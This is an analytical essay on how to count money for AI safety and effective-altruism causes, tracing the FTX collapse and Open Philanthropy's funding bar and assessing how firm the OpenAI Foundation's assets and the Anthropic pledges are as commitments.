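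By May 2022 the sums were larger and the tone was more urgent. In *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, William MacAskill (2022), another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, calculated that a 5% real return on "potential funding", the assets of people who plan to give them to EA causes, would come to about $2 billion a year. He thought even that much would be hard to spend well, especially in AI risk and governance, where few organizations could use such sums. He supposed that the Future Fund, FTX's new grantmaking arm, would give away $300 million that year, which would still be $1.2 billion less than the annual return on the fortunes of Bankman-Fried and his co-founder Gary Wang.

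MacAskill worried more about spending too little than about wasting money. He cited the Gates Foundation as a warning. It gave away about $6 billion a year, more than any other foundation, yet by his figures the assets behind it (including Warren Buffett's pledge) had grown from $100 billion in 2000 to $316 billion. This is good evidence that donors can sincerely intend to give away a fortune and still have more left to give every year.

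He proposed making many small grants as experiments to find projects that could absorb more money. A hundred grants of $100,000 would cost $10 million. If one of them revealed a way to spend $100 million 20% more effectively than the donor's last dollar, the gain would be worth $20 million, which would exceed the cost of all the grants even if the other 99 achieved nothing.

He also argued that people should prepare mainly for futures in which the movement has much more money, since they would have more impact there. This is compatible with the earlier result that a donation does most of its expected good in futures where the large sums never arrive, because an extra organization that can spend money well is worth most when money is plentiful. Founders should therefore plan mainly for futures with much more money, even though donors looking at the same forecast should plan mainly for futures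 without it.

### The objections people made at the time

None of the main objections needed hindsight, since people made all of them before FTX failed in November 2022.

In November 2021 Todd published *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact*, because he had seen people doubt whether their donations would do any good now that large donors were taking all the opportunities. He still thought that earning to give and donating to the Long-Term Future Fund probably did more good than the vast majority of careers. Small donors could find projects too small or obscure for Open Philanthropy to investigate. Someone who ran a small organization commented on the post that prospective donors had assumed everything in EA was fully funded, which made it harder to raise money for groups that Open Philanthropy didn't support.

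In *Let's stop saying funding overhang*, published in July 2022, Todd asked people to drop the term. He objected that "overhang" suggests there is a correct amount of money and that anything beyond it is useless, when returns diminish gradually. He preferred to say that the funding bar had gone up or down. For GiveWell's charities, he said, the bar had fallen from about ten times the value of cash transfers in 2015 to seven times in 2021, and then risen to eight. For longtermist causes, he guessed that it had fallen from 10 units to 2 and then risen to 3.

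These guesses are the closest thing from the period to a measurement of how much the unspent money lowered the value of a dollar. If returns are logarithmic, a 4.6-fold increase in committed money would lower that value from 10 to about 2, which matches Todd's numbers. But Todd offered them only as an illustration and may have had such a curve in mind. GiveWell's bar moved far less, which fits the gentler curve that Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell's giving.

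Cotton-Barratt defended the term that same month, in *What I mean by “funding overhang”*. He described a field where people with projects and people with money keep arriving, and some of them find each other. In an overhang, most of the new money funds nothing that year. More money hardly changes how many people have jobs in the field, while more good people with good projects can usually get funding without displacing anyone. He thought longtermist work was still in this state, but that donations could still be useful. Donors would save the extra money until funding was scarce again, and someone with local knowledge could fund a project that the large funders would never have found. On this view, an overhang delays the good that a dollar does, and how much good is lost by waiting depends on what is left to fund later.

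Other people worried about what the money was doing to the movement. Nathan Young's *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* opened a long public discussion in March 2022, and MacAskill raised many of the same concerns two months later. Lavish spending puts off people who are serious about ethics, he wrote, because they can't judge someone's sincerity from a business-class ticket, whereas a frugal life is hard to fake. Easy money can also keep mediocre projects alive and tempt people to believe whatever funders believe. And people who hear that money is abundant may resent being rejected, as many probably did when the Future Fund turned down more than 95% of applicants in its open call.

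MacAskill considered these problems manageable. But if people are the scarce resource, extra money makes the shortage worse when lavish spending drives away the most committed people. Nobody had measured how often this happened.

The last objection was that the total rested on a few volatile fortunes. Todd had said so in the estimate itself, where he guessed that FTX and the cryptocurrency Ethereum were about five times as volatile as Facebook's shares. A commenter on the forum copy predicted that readers would miss this warning and remember only the headline, and might make choices they would regret if the money disappeared. MacAskill wrote that the total could fall a lot "especially if FTX crashes". He nevertheless credited the movement with raising more than $30 billion for about $200 million of outreach, a return of 150 to 1, which treats the owners' paper wealth as money already raised.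 (He thought the ratio should still be well above 10 to 1 for a reader who doubted that anyone could repeat FTX's success.)

Roman Ugarte redid Todd's calculation in *Dissecting EA's Balance Sheet* (Ugarte, 2022) in mid-2022, after technology shares and cryptocurrencies had fallen. He kept Todd's method and weights, updated some of the values, and estimated the stock at $43 billion. He expected donors to give about $600 million a year, or 1.4% of the stock. His margins of error were $15 billion on the stock and $200 million on the giving, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 2.9%. The top of that range is just short of the 3% target.

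The total had hardly changed, but its composition had become riskier. Moskovitz's wealth was well down and Ugarte had raised the figure for FTX, so the two fortunes now made up about 80% of the money. A commenter on *The 3rd wave of EA is coming* thought the losses were already much larger, estimating that about half of the gains since 2020 had gone. The July newsletter from Giving What We Can (2022) reported that GiveWell no longer expected to have enough money that year to fund all the cost-effective grants it had found. A year earlier, Todd had expected the overhang to last at least five years.

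The volatility should have made a real but modest difference to someone reading the estimate in July 2021. If they gave FTX a one-in-three chance of losing 80% of its value, the $28 billion for longtermist causes would shrink to about $15 billion in the bad outcome and, under logarithmic returns, an extra dollar would be worth 1.9 times as much. Averaged over both outcomes, an extra dollar would be worth about 30% more than it would be with the full $28 billion. Todd thought that even a factor of two in the funding bar rarely changes a decision. A reader could therefore have taken every warning about prices seriously and still concluded that AI safety had far more money than it could use.

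The warnings were about falling prices, not fraud. An organization also needs cash on the dates its salaries are due, and the expected value of a donor's fortune does not guarantee that. The Future Fund had awarded $160 million in grants by September 1, 2022, according to Fortune (2022), and FTX went bankrupt ten weeks later.

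## The FTX collapse and the case for counting only money paid out

The Future Fund opened at the end of February 2022 with money from Bankman-Fried and three of his colleagues. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought it could "in principle" deploy up to $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). It was especially keen on projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, like the megaprojects Todd had asked for.

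By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI got $20 million of this, or 15%, spread over 76 grants. Building the EA movement got $34 million, and biological risks and recovery from catastrophes got $30 million. The fund had also set aside more than $100 million for over 100 "regrantors", outsiders who each had a budget of $100,000 to a few million dollars to give away. By June, the regrantors had used about $31 million of that money.

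Someone asking in 2022 how much FTX money there was for AI safety could have picked any of these numbers:

| What one could count | Amount |
|---|---|
| Bankman-Fried's estimated fortune | $24B |
| The most the Future Fund thought it could deploy in 2022 | $1B |
| Awards to all causes by September 1 | $160M |
| Awards for AI by mid-June | $20M |

MacAskill wrote in May that Bankman-Fried intended to give away essentially all of the $24 billion. That is 1,200 times what the fund had awarded for AI by June.

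### The bankruptcy and the unpaid grants

In early November, the news site CoinDesk reported that Bankman-Fried's hedge fund, Alameda, was in trouble. Binance, a rival exchange, then announced it was selling its large holding of FTX's own token, and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. Young, NunoSempere and colleagues (2022), in *FTX Crisis. What we know and some forecasts on what will happen*, kept a running record of the next few days. Binance agreed in principle to buy FTX's business outside the US, then backed out, citing reports that FTX had mishandled customer funds. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. Bankman-Fried's fortune had "all but evaporated", according to Beaty and Gamboa (2022), in *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles*. A jury later convicted him of fraud.

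The Future Fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy. They said they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its committed grants. The $160 million was therefore the amount the fund had promised, and some grantees never got the money.

Other organizations changed their plans almost immediately. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in a comment on the running record that he would probably delay major expenses for a few weeks and plan for a possible funding shortage. Ozzie Gooen, who runs a small research group, put off some large spending decisions for a week or two.

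Even money that had already reached a charity wasn't safe. When a company goes bankrupt, its estate can try to recover gifts the company made beforehand, known as a clawback, to repay more of its debts. GiveWell had received FTX money and passed it on to its top charities in May and June 2022. It said it would cooperate in returning the donation and expected to pay FTX's creditors $1.5 million out of its own funds. The charities kept what they had received, but GiveWell's later grants would probably fall by the same amount, so over time the donation would add nothing to what it gave away.

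### Open Philanthropy's pause and its higher bar

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had no money in FTX, but a falling stock market had already shrunk its assets. It reported during 2022 that its available assets had fallen by about 40% since the end of 2021. It had tentatively planned to give $500 million to GiveWell's charities that year but gave $350 million, according to its report *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*.

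In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and building the EA community. Karnofsky, who announced the pause, expected Open Philanthropy to have to raise its funding bar for longtermist grants, because many groups that had relied on FTX would now apply to it, it had less money than a year earlier, and the number of people doing longtermist work was still growing. It still honored existing commitments and made some urgent grants. It also invited Future Fund grantees affected by the collapse to apply, in a post titled *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by...*, but it didn't guarantee them anything and said it would judge them by its usual standard.

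The pause lasted only about a month. Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* describes how it chose the new bar. Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants it had made over the previous 18 months, along with some grants from FTX-linked funders, and sorted them into tiers. They then compared the cost of funding each tier with what Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its capital had to last 20 to 50 years. (With a 5% real return, a donor can spend about 8% of the starting capital each year for 20 years, or 5.5% for 50.) About 40% of the past grant money would clearly have passed the new bar, and another 30% would have passed under certain conditions. Karnofsky's best single estimate of the share that would pass was 55%.

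Almost half of Open Philanthropy's recent longtermist grantmaking, measured in dollars, would have fallen below the new bar. But the grants it recommended across all causes rose from about $400 million in 2021 to more than $650 million in 2022, and it expected its longtermist funding to stay flat or rise. It raised the bar because more good projects were competing for the money. Even with the higher bar, it would still have to roughly double its longtermist spending to use up the capital within about 20 years.

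Open Philanthropy published a numerical bar for its global health grants but not for its longtermist ones. In July 2022, it wanted each global health dollar to do about 1,100 to 1,200 times as much good as giving that dollar to someone with an income of $50,000. It later raised this to slightly over 2,000 times, an increase of about 75%. By then its assets had fallen by about a third from the end of 2021. Under logarithmic returns, losing a third of the money makes the next dollar worth 50% more, so the bar rose somewhat more than the loss alone would explain. Open Philanthropy also gave other reasons for the change.

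### Todd's $46 billion after the crash

I redo Todd's 2021 table with prices from November 2022. His largest entry was 90% of Moskovitz's wealth, which Bloomberg put at $11.3 billion that month. Adding about $3 billion of foundation assets that Bloomberg had missed gives $14.3 billion, and 90% of that is $12.9 billion. The FTX entry falls to zero. I halve the $2 billion from other cryptocurrency donors, though both the original figure and the halving are guesses. The remaining entries depend mostly on many smaller donors, so I leave them unchanged.

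| Donors | July 2021 | November 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | $22.5B | $12.9B | −$9.6B |
| FTX team | $16.5B | $0 | −$16.5B |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | $2.0B | $1.0B | −$1.0B |
| GiveWell's other donors | $3.3B | $3.3B | $0 |
| Everyone else | $1.8B | $1.8B | $0 |
| Total | $46.1B | $19.0B | −$27.1B |

The total fell by 59%. FTX accounts for 61% of the loss, the fall in Moskovitz's wealth for 35%, and the other cryptocurrency donors for 4%. Most of Moskovitz's loss came from falling share prices, so roughly a third of the total loss was unrelated to FTX.

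This split depends on which estimate of Moskovitz's wealth one uses. Forbes put it at only $5.8 billion, which would lower the total to $11.3 billion and make FTX responsible for 47% of the loss. The higher estimate is more believable, because Moskovitz endorsed it and it fits the 40% fall that Open Philanthropy reported. Taking 40% off Todd's $22.5 billion leaves $13.5 billion.

Longtermist causes lost a larger share. Assuming they could expect half of Open Philanthropy's money and all of FTX's, their expected funding fell from about $28 billion to $6.4 billion, a loss of 77%. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar would then be more than four times as valuable as before.

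Todd (2023) estimated in *My updates after FTX* that capital had fallen to about a third of its previous level since the summer of 2022, but that the value of extra money, and the funding bar, had only doubled, because future donations also count. Under logarithmic returns, these two estimates are consistent if he expected future donors to bring about as much as the movement still had. If capital fell from 3 units to 1 and expected future donations stayed at 1, the total fell from 4 to 2, which would double the value of extra money. So even after FTX, Todd was counting a lot of money that nobody had yet committed.

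The Future Fund never returned, but Coefficient Giving recovered some of its lost wealth. By its own account, its assets had fallen by half and then regained half of that loss by March 2024, which would leave them at about three-quarters of their peak.

### The shortages of 2023

In August 2023, two small funders said they were unusually short of money: the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports building the EA movement. Longterm Wiki's *EA Institutions' Response to the FTX Collapse*, a secondary source, puts the Long-Term Future Fund's gap at roughly $450,000 a month and the EA Infrastructure Fund's at roughly $550,000. At the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant size of $43,000, its gap equaled about ten grants a month.

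Together the two gaps come to $12 million a year, which is less than 0.1% of the $19 billion that remained in Todd's table and about 0.2% of the $6.4 billion for longtermist causes. The richest donors could easily have afforded to cover them. But Open Philanthropy was trying to make its capital last for decades, and it had just decided that many projects it used to fund were no longer good enough. The unspent money didn't help a researcher whose $43,000 grant application was waiting in an underfunded queue.

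An October 2023 forum survey of the funding landscape, which Longterm Wiki (2023) summarizes, found that the number of funding bodies was growing but that gaps remained in AI safety and EA infrastructure. In March 2024, Coefficient Giving said the gap the Future Fund had left in AI risk and pandemic prevention was still sizable.

### Why one might count only payments

After FTX, it is tempting to ignore unspent money completely, and there are good reasons for doing so.

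An extra dollar does less good in a large field because earlier dollars have already paid for the best projects, but unspent money hasn't paid for any. When the Future Fund closed, it had awarded less than 1% of Bankman-Fried's estimated $24 billion, and the good projects that the rest was supposed to fund still needed money. A donor who had turned down one of those projects, expecting FTX to pay for it, had left it unfunded.

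Donors can also redirect unspent money without breaking a promise. Open Philanthropy cut its tentative GiveWell allocation by $150 million because of the stock market. When it set its new longtermist bar, it was still reconsidering how to split its funding, and it assumed that longtermist work would end up with 30–50% of the total. The difference between 30% and 50% of its remaining $12.9 billion is $2.6 billion, so AI safety could lose money even if the donor is sincere and share prices don't change.

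People also act on the belief that money is coming. They leave jobs, found organizations, hire staff and sign leases. Todd had encouraged people who were earning to give to consider switching careers, and some of these decisions are hard to undo. Someone who quits a well-paid job because of a fortune that doesn't arrive may lose much more than a donor who ignores one that does, since the donor may give one year's donation to the wrong cause but can choose differently the next year.

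Payments are also easier to check. In November 2022, Forbes and Bloomberg differed by a factor of about two on the wealth of a single donor. The two figures for Coefficient Giving's 2025 AI spending, $351 million and $409 million, differ by about a sixth, probably mostly because they include different grants. Anyone with access to the grant records can try to settle the disagreement. Counting only payments also prevents a donor from making a field look better funded by announcing a large gift and not paying it.

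GiveWell's experience is a small problem for the view that only money paid out should count, since it had to plan to return money it had received and passed on. But clawbacks are rare, and a careful auditor could correct the total afterwards.

### What a count of payments leaves out

But past payments can be a poor guide to what an extra dollar will achieve, and they were in 2022, the year that seems to support counting only money paid out. Open Philanthropy's grants rose by more than 60% that year, and the Future Fund awarded another $160 million. Anyone measuring neglectedness by that year's grants would have concluded that the movement's causes were much less neglected than in 2021. Yet by the end of the year, according to Todd, an extra dollar was worth about twice as much as it had been in the summer, so the count of grants had moved in the wrong direction.

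Many of the Future Fund's awards were never paid, so it is fair to exclude them. But this does little to defend counting only payments, because Open Philanthropy's increase is enough by itself to produce the wrong answer. A count of payments would eventually have caught up, but by then a donor would have missed the period when their money was most useful.

Counting only payments also treats all unpaid grants alike. Suppose a charity has a signed three-year grant from Open Philanthropy and has received only the first year's money. A new donor who pays for the second year is mostly replacing money that will arrive anyway. Open Philanthropy kept its existing commitments even during the pause, so counting the rest of that grant as zero would have been a mistake. To a lesser extent, a gift also replaces future money when it goes to a project that a large funder is likely to pick up next year.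 The gift might let the work start a year earlier, which can be valuable, but the project would probably have been funded without it.

Expected money also affects what funders do today. One commenter on Karnofsky's announcement pointed out that if a funder can predict that its funding bar will fall later, it should probably lower the bar now, since otherwise it will turn down good projects now and fund worse ones later. A funder who follows this advice spends more this year because it expects more money next year, so the opportunities left for other donors depend partly on money that hasn't arrived. But the advice only works for changes that funders can foresee. The FTX collapse was a surprise, and another commenter noted that the bar needed to rise after it.

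The point about irreversible choices is a good one, but it doesn't justify counting unspent commitments as zero. Someone can think a fortune has a 50% chance of arriving and still refuse to quit their job over it, because being wrong would hurt them badly. They can also keep six months of savings or ask for the grant in advance. It makes more sense to estimate the money honestly and then be careful about which decisions rely on that estimate.

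In 2021, longtermist causes could expect about $11 billion from Open Philanthropy and $16.5 billion from FTX. Cotton-Barratt recommends averaging the value of a dollar over the possible outcomes. By that method, and ignoring the risk to Open Philanthropy's share, a reader who gave the FTX money a 50% chance of arriving should have counted it as about $4.8 billion of certain money. A reader who gave it a 10% chance should have counted it as about $0.7 billion. Both figures are well above zero dollars paid out but far below Todd's $16.5 billion.

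Counting unspent money as zero would have been very close to right for FTX but badly wrong for Moskovitz, who had the other large fortune in Todd's table. His wealth fell sharply, but his foundation still funded $409 million of AI safety grants in 2025, about ten times what the whole movement had spent on AI risk in 2019. Because we can't know in advance which donors will pay out, I think discounting unspent money is clearly better than counting all of it or none of it, though FTX shows that the discount should often be large.

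### Which parts of the FTX case apply to other donors

Fraud made the collapse faster and more complete than an ordinary crash would have been. FTX went from a working exchange to bankruptcy in less than two weeks. The fraud also exposed grantees to clawbacks. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026), Jeff Kaufman, a biosecurity researcher who has written about the coming donations from Anthropic staff, said that nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. A fall in the share price would reduce what those donors can give in future, but charities could keep what they had already received.

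However, fraud may have made little difference to the total. If FTX had been honest but had lost 80% of its value, which Todd had said could easily happen, its founders would have kept about $3.3 billion, and the table's new total would have been $22.3 billion instead of $19 billion. Nobody knows whether an honest FTX would have lost that much, but the guess isn't extreme, because 2022 was a terrible year for cryptocurrency.

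The difference would have mattered a great deal to people who already had grants. Even $3.3 billion is about twenty times the Future Fund's total awards, so the founders could probably have honored every award if they could sell some of their shares. When Open Philanthropy lost 40% of its assets, it raised its standard for new applicants but kept paying existing grantees. An ordinary crash mainly threatens money that donors have not yet promised to anyone in particular. A signed grant from a solvent donor is much safer than a share of that donor's future giving, so it should be discounted much less.

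Relying on a few donors is risky even without fraud. Two fortunes made up 85% of Todd's total, and both fell in the same year because investors turned against both technology shares and cryptocurrency. Having two big donors therefore gave the field less protection than it seemed to. The surviving funder also received more applications just as it had less money, because the other funder's grantees had no one else to ask. The same could happen to any field whose donors all hold shares in one industry.

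## How firm the commitments are, from foundation assets to AI company shares

Most of the money that people now expect for AI safety comes from a single industry, largely as shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. The table ranks the main holdings by how certain the money is and how soon someone could spend it. The sums are for all causes, and AI safety will get only part of them.

| Holding | Size | Legal status | Earliest use | Paid out so far |
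|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's 2021 gift | $665M when given | A charity owns it | Now | Some of it |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune | About $17B in early 2024 | Partly in a foundation, mostly personal | Now | Most of the $8B that Coefficient Giving has directed |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167B at the end of 2025 | A charity owns it, almost all as unlisted shares | As it sells shares | Several hundred million dollars |
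| Anthropic employees' pledges and company match | About $66B | Pledges, many through DAFs | Spring 2027 for most shares | Mostly still locked up |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $70B | Anthropic owns it | No date set | Nothing announced |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112B | Revocable | Mostly by November 2027 | Recipients undecided |

The Anthropic rows use the listing price of $83 a share.

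### Money that donors can already spend

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. This is the firmest commitment because FLI received the money outright and Buterin can't take it back. Much of it also stays in or near AI safety because of FLI's purpose.

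FLI may not have spent the gift quickly. In the summer of 2021 it announced a $25 million grants program, less than 4% of the gift, and as a public charity it has no duty to pay out 5% a year. The $665 million is what FLI received in 2021, when cryptocurrency prices were high, and FLI has had five years to spend it, so the figure isn't a reliable guide to its current balance. The $1.85 billion estimate for 2026 leaves out any spending by FLI, which isn't on the estimate's list of funders.

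Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune is much larger, but the law reserves less of it for charity. If Todd's July 2021 figure of $22.5 billion was close to the peak, the partial recovery Coefficient Giving described in March 2024 would put the fortune at about $17 billion. Moskovitz's tweet from late 2022 suggests that only about $3 billion was in a foundation then. The 5% rule would require the foundation to pay out roughly $150 million a year. The couple own the rest and could lawfully keep it.

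In practice they have given far more than the law requires. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*), most of it theirs. It expects to commit about $1 billion to AI in 2026 alone. A donor who kept making grants through the 2022 crash is more likely to give than a foundation with a legal duty and no record, so this fortune ranks above several holdings that are legally more secure.

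The couple were also early investors in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit they have not named, to avoid profiting from it personally. The stake is a firmer commitment than the other Anthropic holdings in the table because the nonprofit can't simply hand the shares back, though it may have to wait until spring to sell them, as most Anthropic shareholders do. The sum could be large, since even half a percent of Anthropic would have been worth $7.5 billion at the listing price, or more than 40% of the rest of the couple's fortune.

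Expected AI money has already changed how Coefficient Giving uses its existing money. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more future funding for that kind of work. One commenter on Karnofsky's 2022 announcement had recommended this. Global health charities are therefore already gaining from the AI fortunes, although most of the new donors cannot yet sell their shares.

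### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $167 billion, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The increase came from the large stake the foundation got when OpenAI reorganized as a for-profit company in October 2025, rather than from donations.

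About $140.2 billion of the total was equity in the company, and the other $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. When OpenAI announced the reorganization, it described a warrant that would give the foundation more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. If the $26.8 billion is that warrant, it can't fund salaries this decade. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) gave a lower figure of about $130 billion for the foundation's 26% stake. The true value today is probably higher than any of these numbers, since investors have raised their valuation of OpenAI during 2026.

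The foundation isn't a private foundation, so the rule requiring a 5% annual payout doesn't apply to it. If it did, the foundation could owe more than $8 billion a year on its $167 billion. In 2025 it gave away about $41 million, or 0.02% of what it held at the end of the year.

Almost all of that came from one program. In December 2025 the foundation gave $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 American nonprofits, as the Chinese finance account 理财随手记 (2026) recounts in *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？*. Manifund counted none of the foundation's 2025 giving as AI safety. The article, an AI-generated summary of public information, also describes the foundation's October 2025 commitment of $25 billion, which covers health and curing diseases as well as technical work to make society resilient to AI. The foundation hasn't promised any specific share of the $25 billion to AI resilience.

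By early December 2026, the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). One could therefore put its giving at hundreds of billions of dollars by counting assets, tens of billions by counting announcements, billions by counting approvals, or hundreds of millions by counting payments.

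The gap between the last two is the least worrying, because funders often pay grants in installments and these grants are only months old.

The gap between announcements and approvals is more serious. At $1 billion every eight months, the foundation would take almost 17 years to approve $25 billion, and more than a century to approve $167 billion. That pace will probably rise. The foundation gave about $7.6 million in 2024, and during 2026 it hired more staff and explained more of its priorities. Its grantmaking grew from $41 million to more than $1 billion in a year, so it is not refusing to spend. Still, its assets could easily grow faster than its grants for a long time, as the Gates Foundation's did.

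Selling the shares is also a problem because OpenAI is not yet listed, so the foundation has to find private buyers or wait for a listing. The foundation can also appoint OpenAI's board. A charity that controls a company and depends on its share price may be reluctant to fund work that could hurt the company, such as advocacy for strict regulation. This reluctance could considerably affect funding for AI safety, though it matters little for disease research.

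I would still rank the foundation above the Anthropic pledges, because no founder or employee can change their mind and keep the foundation's money. It is uncertain how much the foundation will sell, how soon, and for which causes.

### Anthropic's employees and the company match

Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in its November 2026 listing, for a total of about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, November 20, 2026). This includes the extra shares that its underwriters had an option to buy. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. None of the money raised was a charitable donation, but the listing matters for charity because it gave existing shareholders' shares a public price and set dates when they can start selling them.

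The employees' money is likely to arrive first. About half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees take part in a program for donating shares. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee, and one for each pledged by a newer employee. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) explains the terms and cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would bring in about $53 billion of matching shares. Both figures assume a share price of $95.

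An average match of 2.3 shares per pledged share implies that about two-thirds of the pledged stock gets the 3-for-1 rate. Most of the employee money therefore depends on a fairly small group of people who joined early. If the pledges come only from current staff, the average is close to $9 million per participant before the match, but early employees surely pledged far more than that and recent hires far less.

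The match makes people more likely to pledge, but it also increases the loss to charity if they don't follow through. If a long-serving employee withdrew a pledge of one share, charity would lose that share and probably the three that the company would have added. The company pays the match in its own stock, so the match doesn't protect donors from a fall in the share price.

Most shareholders face a lock-up of up to 180 days from the prospectus date of November 18. It runs to May 17, 2027, but could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. Until the lock-up ends, many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares, so a charity can't count on this money to hire people in January.

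Shares in a DAF are much more firmly committed to charity than pledged shares, but there is still no deadline for granting the money, and the donor could recommend grants to a university or an animal shelter. The employee program therefore makes it quite likely that the money will go to charity, but does much less to determine when or to which charity.

### The Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026 Anthropic announced its own fund, which would start with 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved. The company later contributed 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the listing price. The 5% refers to its fully diluted shares at the end of June, which include shares it may have to issue later. After the listing, the fund's stake was closer to 4.7% of the company.

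The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company chose this form over a charity so that it could move between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people.

This flexibility makes the commitment less firm, because the owner of an LLC can usually take its assets back, while a charity that closes generally has to pass its assets to another charity. Anthropic has promised to say more in the coming months about how it will govern the fund, and strict rules could make the commitment much firmer. For now, the public has only the company's promise, with no timetable for payments.

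The fund could also grow, because the board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 listing price, which would put the first step at $124.50. On December 4 the shares briefly reached $124.17, 33 cents below that. Another 2% would have been worth about $45 billion at $124.50, more than Coefficient Giving has directed in its entire history. However, the board doesn't have to add anything, and Anthropic hasn't yet said exactly how it will measure the rises in value.

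It isn't obvious that much of this money is for AI safety. Anthropic says it does most of its mission work, including research on safety and on how its models work, inside the company. Its main example of what the fund might do is help workers who lose out from AI. It has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

Anthropic's gifts so far follow the same pattern. It has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits. In November it pledged $50 million, from outside the Public Benefit Fund, to a DAF for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first $500,000 went to groups including a food bank, a winter shelter and a firefighters' toy program. These may all be good causes, but none of the gifts pays for independent research on AI safety, and they total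 $400 million, less than 1% of what the Public Benefit Fund held at the listing.

### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. At $83 a share, the pledges are worth $112 billion, more than either the Public Benefit Fund or the employee program, but they are also the least certain money in the table. Anthropic describes them in its listing documents as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they are not legally binding. The founders have not yet decided how much they will give in any year, or to whom.

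The founders also have the longest lock-up, at up to 365 days from the prospectus. They may be able to sell some shares around day 180, in May 2027. The rest stay locked until November 18, 2027, or until Anthropic reports that year's third-quarter results, whichever comes first. A safety organization could therefore wait a year for most of this money even if a founder had already decided to fund it.

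The founders might delay giving because their shares carry influence over the company. A founder who thinks the next few years will be dangerous might want to give quickly, but might also want to keep as much say as possible in what Anthropic does. Financial need is a less plausible reason for delay, since the 20% they would keep after fulfilling the pledge would be worth $28 billion at the listing price, or an average of $4 billion each.

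Founders can also give their money to causes that people in AI safety did not expect. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that at least one of the founders would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings program for children. Such a donation would count toward the pledge, because the founders promised to give the money away but did not promise it to AI safety.

### How the total moves with the share price

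The best-known total is TechCrunch's $156 billion, based on a share price of about $95. It covers the fund, the employees' pledges and the company match, but not the founders' pledge. Canelakes recalculated the total for Fortune and got $144 billion at the closing price on November 23 and $136 billion at the listing price. The table extends the calculation to other prices and adds the founders' pledge, holding the number of pledged shares fixed.

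| Price per share | When | Fund, employees and match | Founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $73.85 | Low in late November | $121B | $100B |
| $83.00 | Listing price | $136B | $112B |
| $87.64 | Close on November 23 | $144B | $118B |
| $95.00 | Early trading on November 19 | $156B | $128B |
| $106.45 | Close on November 30 | $175B | $144B |
| $114.44 | Morning of December 4 | $188B | $154B |

The late-November low and the November 30 close come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The last price comes from 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*, which reported that the shares had risen for seven straight trading days, reached a record $124.17 on December 4, and then fell to $114.44 within minutes of the market opening.

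Between the late-November low and that record, the three holdings in TechCrunch's total gained about $83 billion on paper, although nobody had given or promised any more shares. That gain is about 45 times what philanthropists expect to spend on AI safety in 2026.

Whether a substantial part of the money arrives at all is probably still a bigger question than the share price, at least within the range in the table. Even at $73.85, the three holdings were worth 65 times the field's expected philanthropic funding for 2026. If the price fell 80% from the listing price, they would still be worth about $27 billion. The price matters more to a charity that has planned around a particular donor's shares.

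The market price also applies only to the shares being traded. The founders, the employees and the company have together set aside about 3 billion shares, nearly three times as many as Anthropic sold in its record-breaking listing. If the owners tried to sell them all within a few months, the price would probably fall a lot. Todd had the same worry about the FTX founders' holdings. The problem is less severe for Anthropic because it is much larger and more widely held, but the donors will still have to spread out their sales, which will slow their giving even if they are all sincere.

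A crash in AI shares would also reduce the value of the OpenAI Foundation's assets, the Anthropic pledges and Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake all at once. Of the holdings in the first table, only FLI's money and the rest of the Moskovitz–Tuna fortune are not mainly shares in AI companies, and much of the latter has been in Facebook's parent company, Meta, which is investing heavily in AI.

### Whether donors keep such promises

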